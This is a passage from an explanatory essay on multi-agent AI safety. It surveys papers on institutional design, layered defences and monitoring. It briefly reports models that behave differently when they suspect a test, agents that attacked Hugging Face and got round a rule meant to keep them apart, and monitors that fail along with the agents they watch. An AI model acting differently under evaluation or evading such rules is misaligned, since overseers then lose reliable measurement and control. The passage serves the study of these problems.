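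Models that recognise tests complicate all of these methods. Suspicion of a test shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. In those transcripts, the model may have behaved better than it would in real use, or worse if it thought nothing was at stake. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Simulated villages and games are probably easier to recognise as tests than single requests copied from real use. All the copies in a group may also recognise the test at once, and running more copies would then not average out the error.

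### Changing the rules before the agents

Some researchers would put more effort into the rules that govern how agents interact. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that even aligned agents can produce unsafe results when they share limited resources such as computing power or a codebase. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes that alignment research cover the whole system, including its roles, incentives and accountability, because training may have limited influence on how agents behave in practice. The restaurant bookings illustrate this view, since a cancellation fee would stop assistants from reserving every table in town, and nobody would have to retrain the assistants or know which models they run on.

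*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first arise as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might search for filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, although none could do the whole job. Tests of individual agents could then miss the arrival of a dangerous capability. The paper proposes four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents deal with one another, basic safety for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market design would keep agents away from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check important outputs before they take effect.

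Rules, however, work only if agents obey them or somebody can enforce them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) cites a paper titled *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough: Prosocial Agents for Cooperative AI*. OpenAI had meant each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work alone, which was a rule of sorts, but they got round it. Tomašev and colleagues also say that their layers give robust protection if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches may fail when they do, which is why Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

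The experimental evidence that rules affect outcomes is mixed so far. Shen and colleagues found that whether a consultancy was flat or hierarchical made little difference, while the choice of model made a large one. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, naming a chief executive or prescribing teams also changed little. But these experiments only changed who reported to whom, not what an agent gained or lost by its behaviour, as fees, fines and reputations do. Seyedin and colleagues found nearly complete cooperation in mixed groups where an elected manager could reward and punish.

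In practice, the two camps differ mostly in emphasis. Tomašev and colleagues include the safety of individual agents as one of their layers, and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends both aligned agents and good institutions, with people keeping authority over the goals. Anthropic also calls for both training environments that put social pressure on agents and redesigned systems in which agents can deal with one another.

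*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* also calls for experiments that compare institutions systematically. These would also matter for testing models, because rules change which dispositions are dangerous, as punishment does in the public goods game. A developer that measures how many selfish agents a group can absorb would therefore need to repeat the measurement whenever the rules change.
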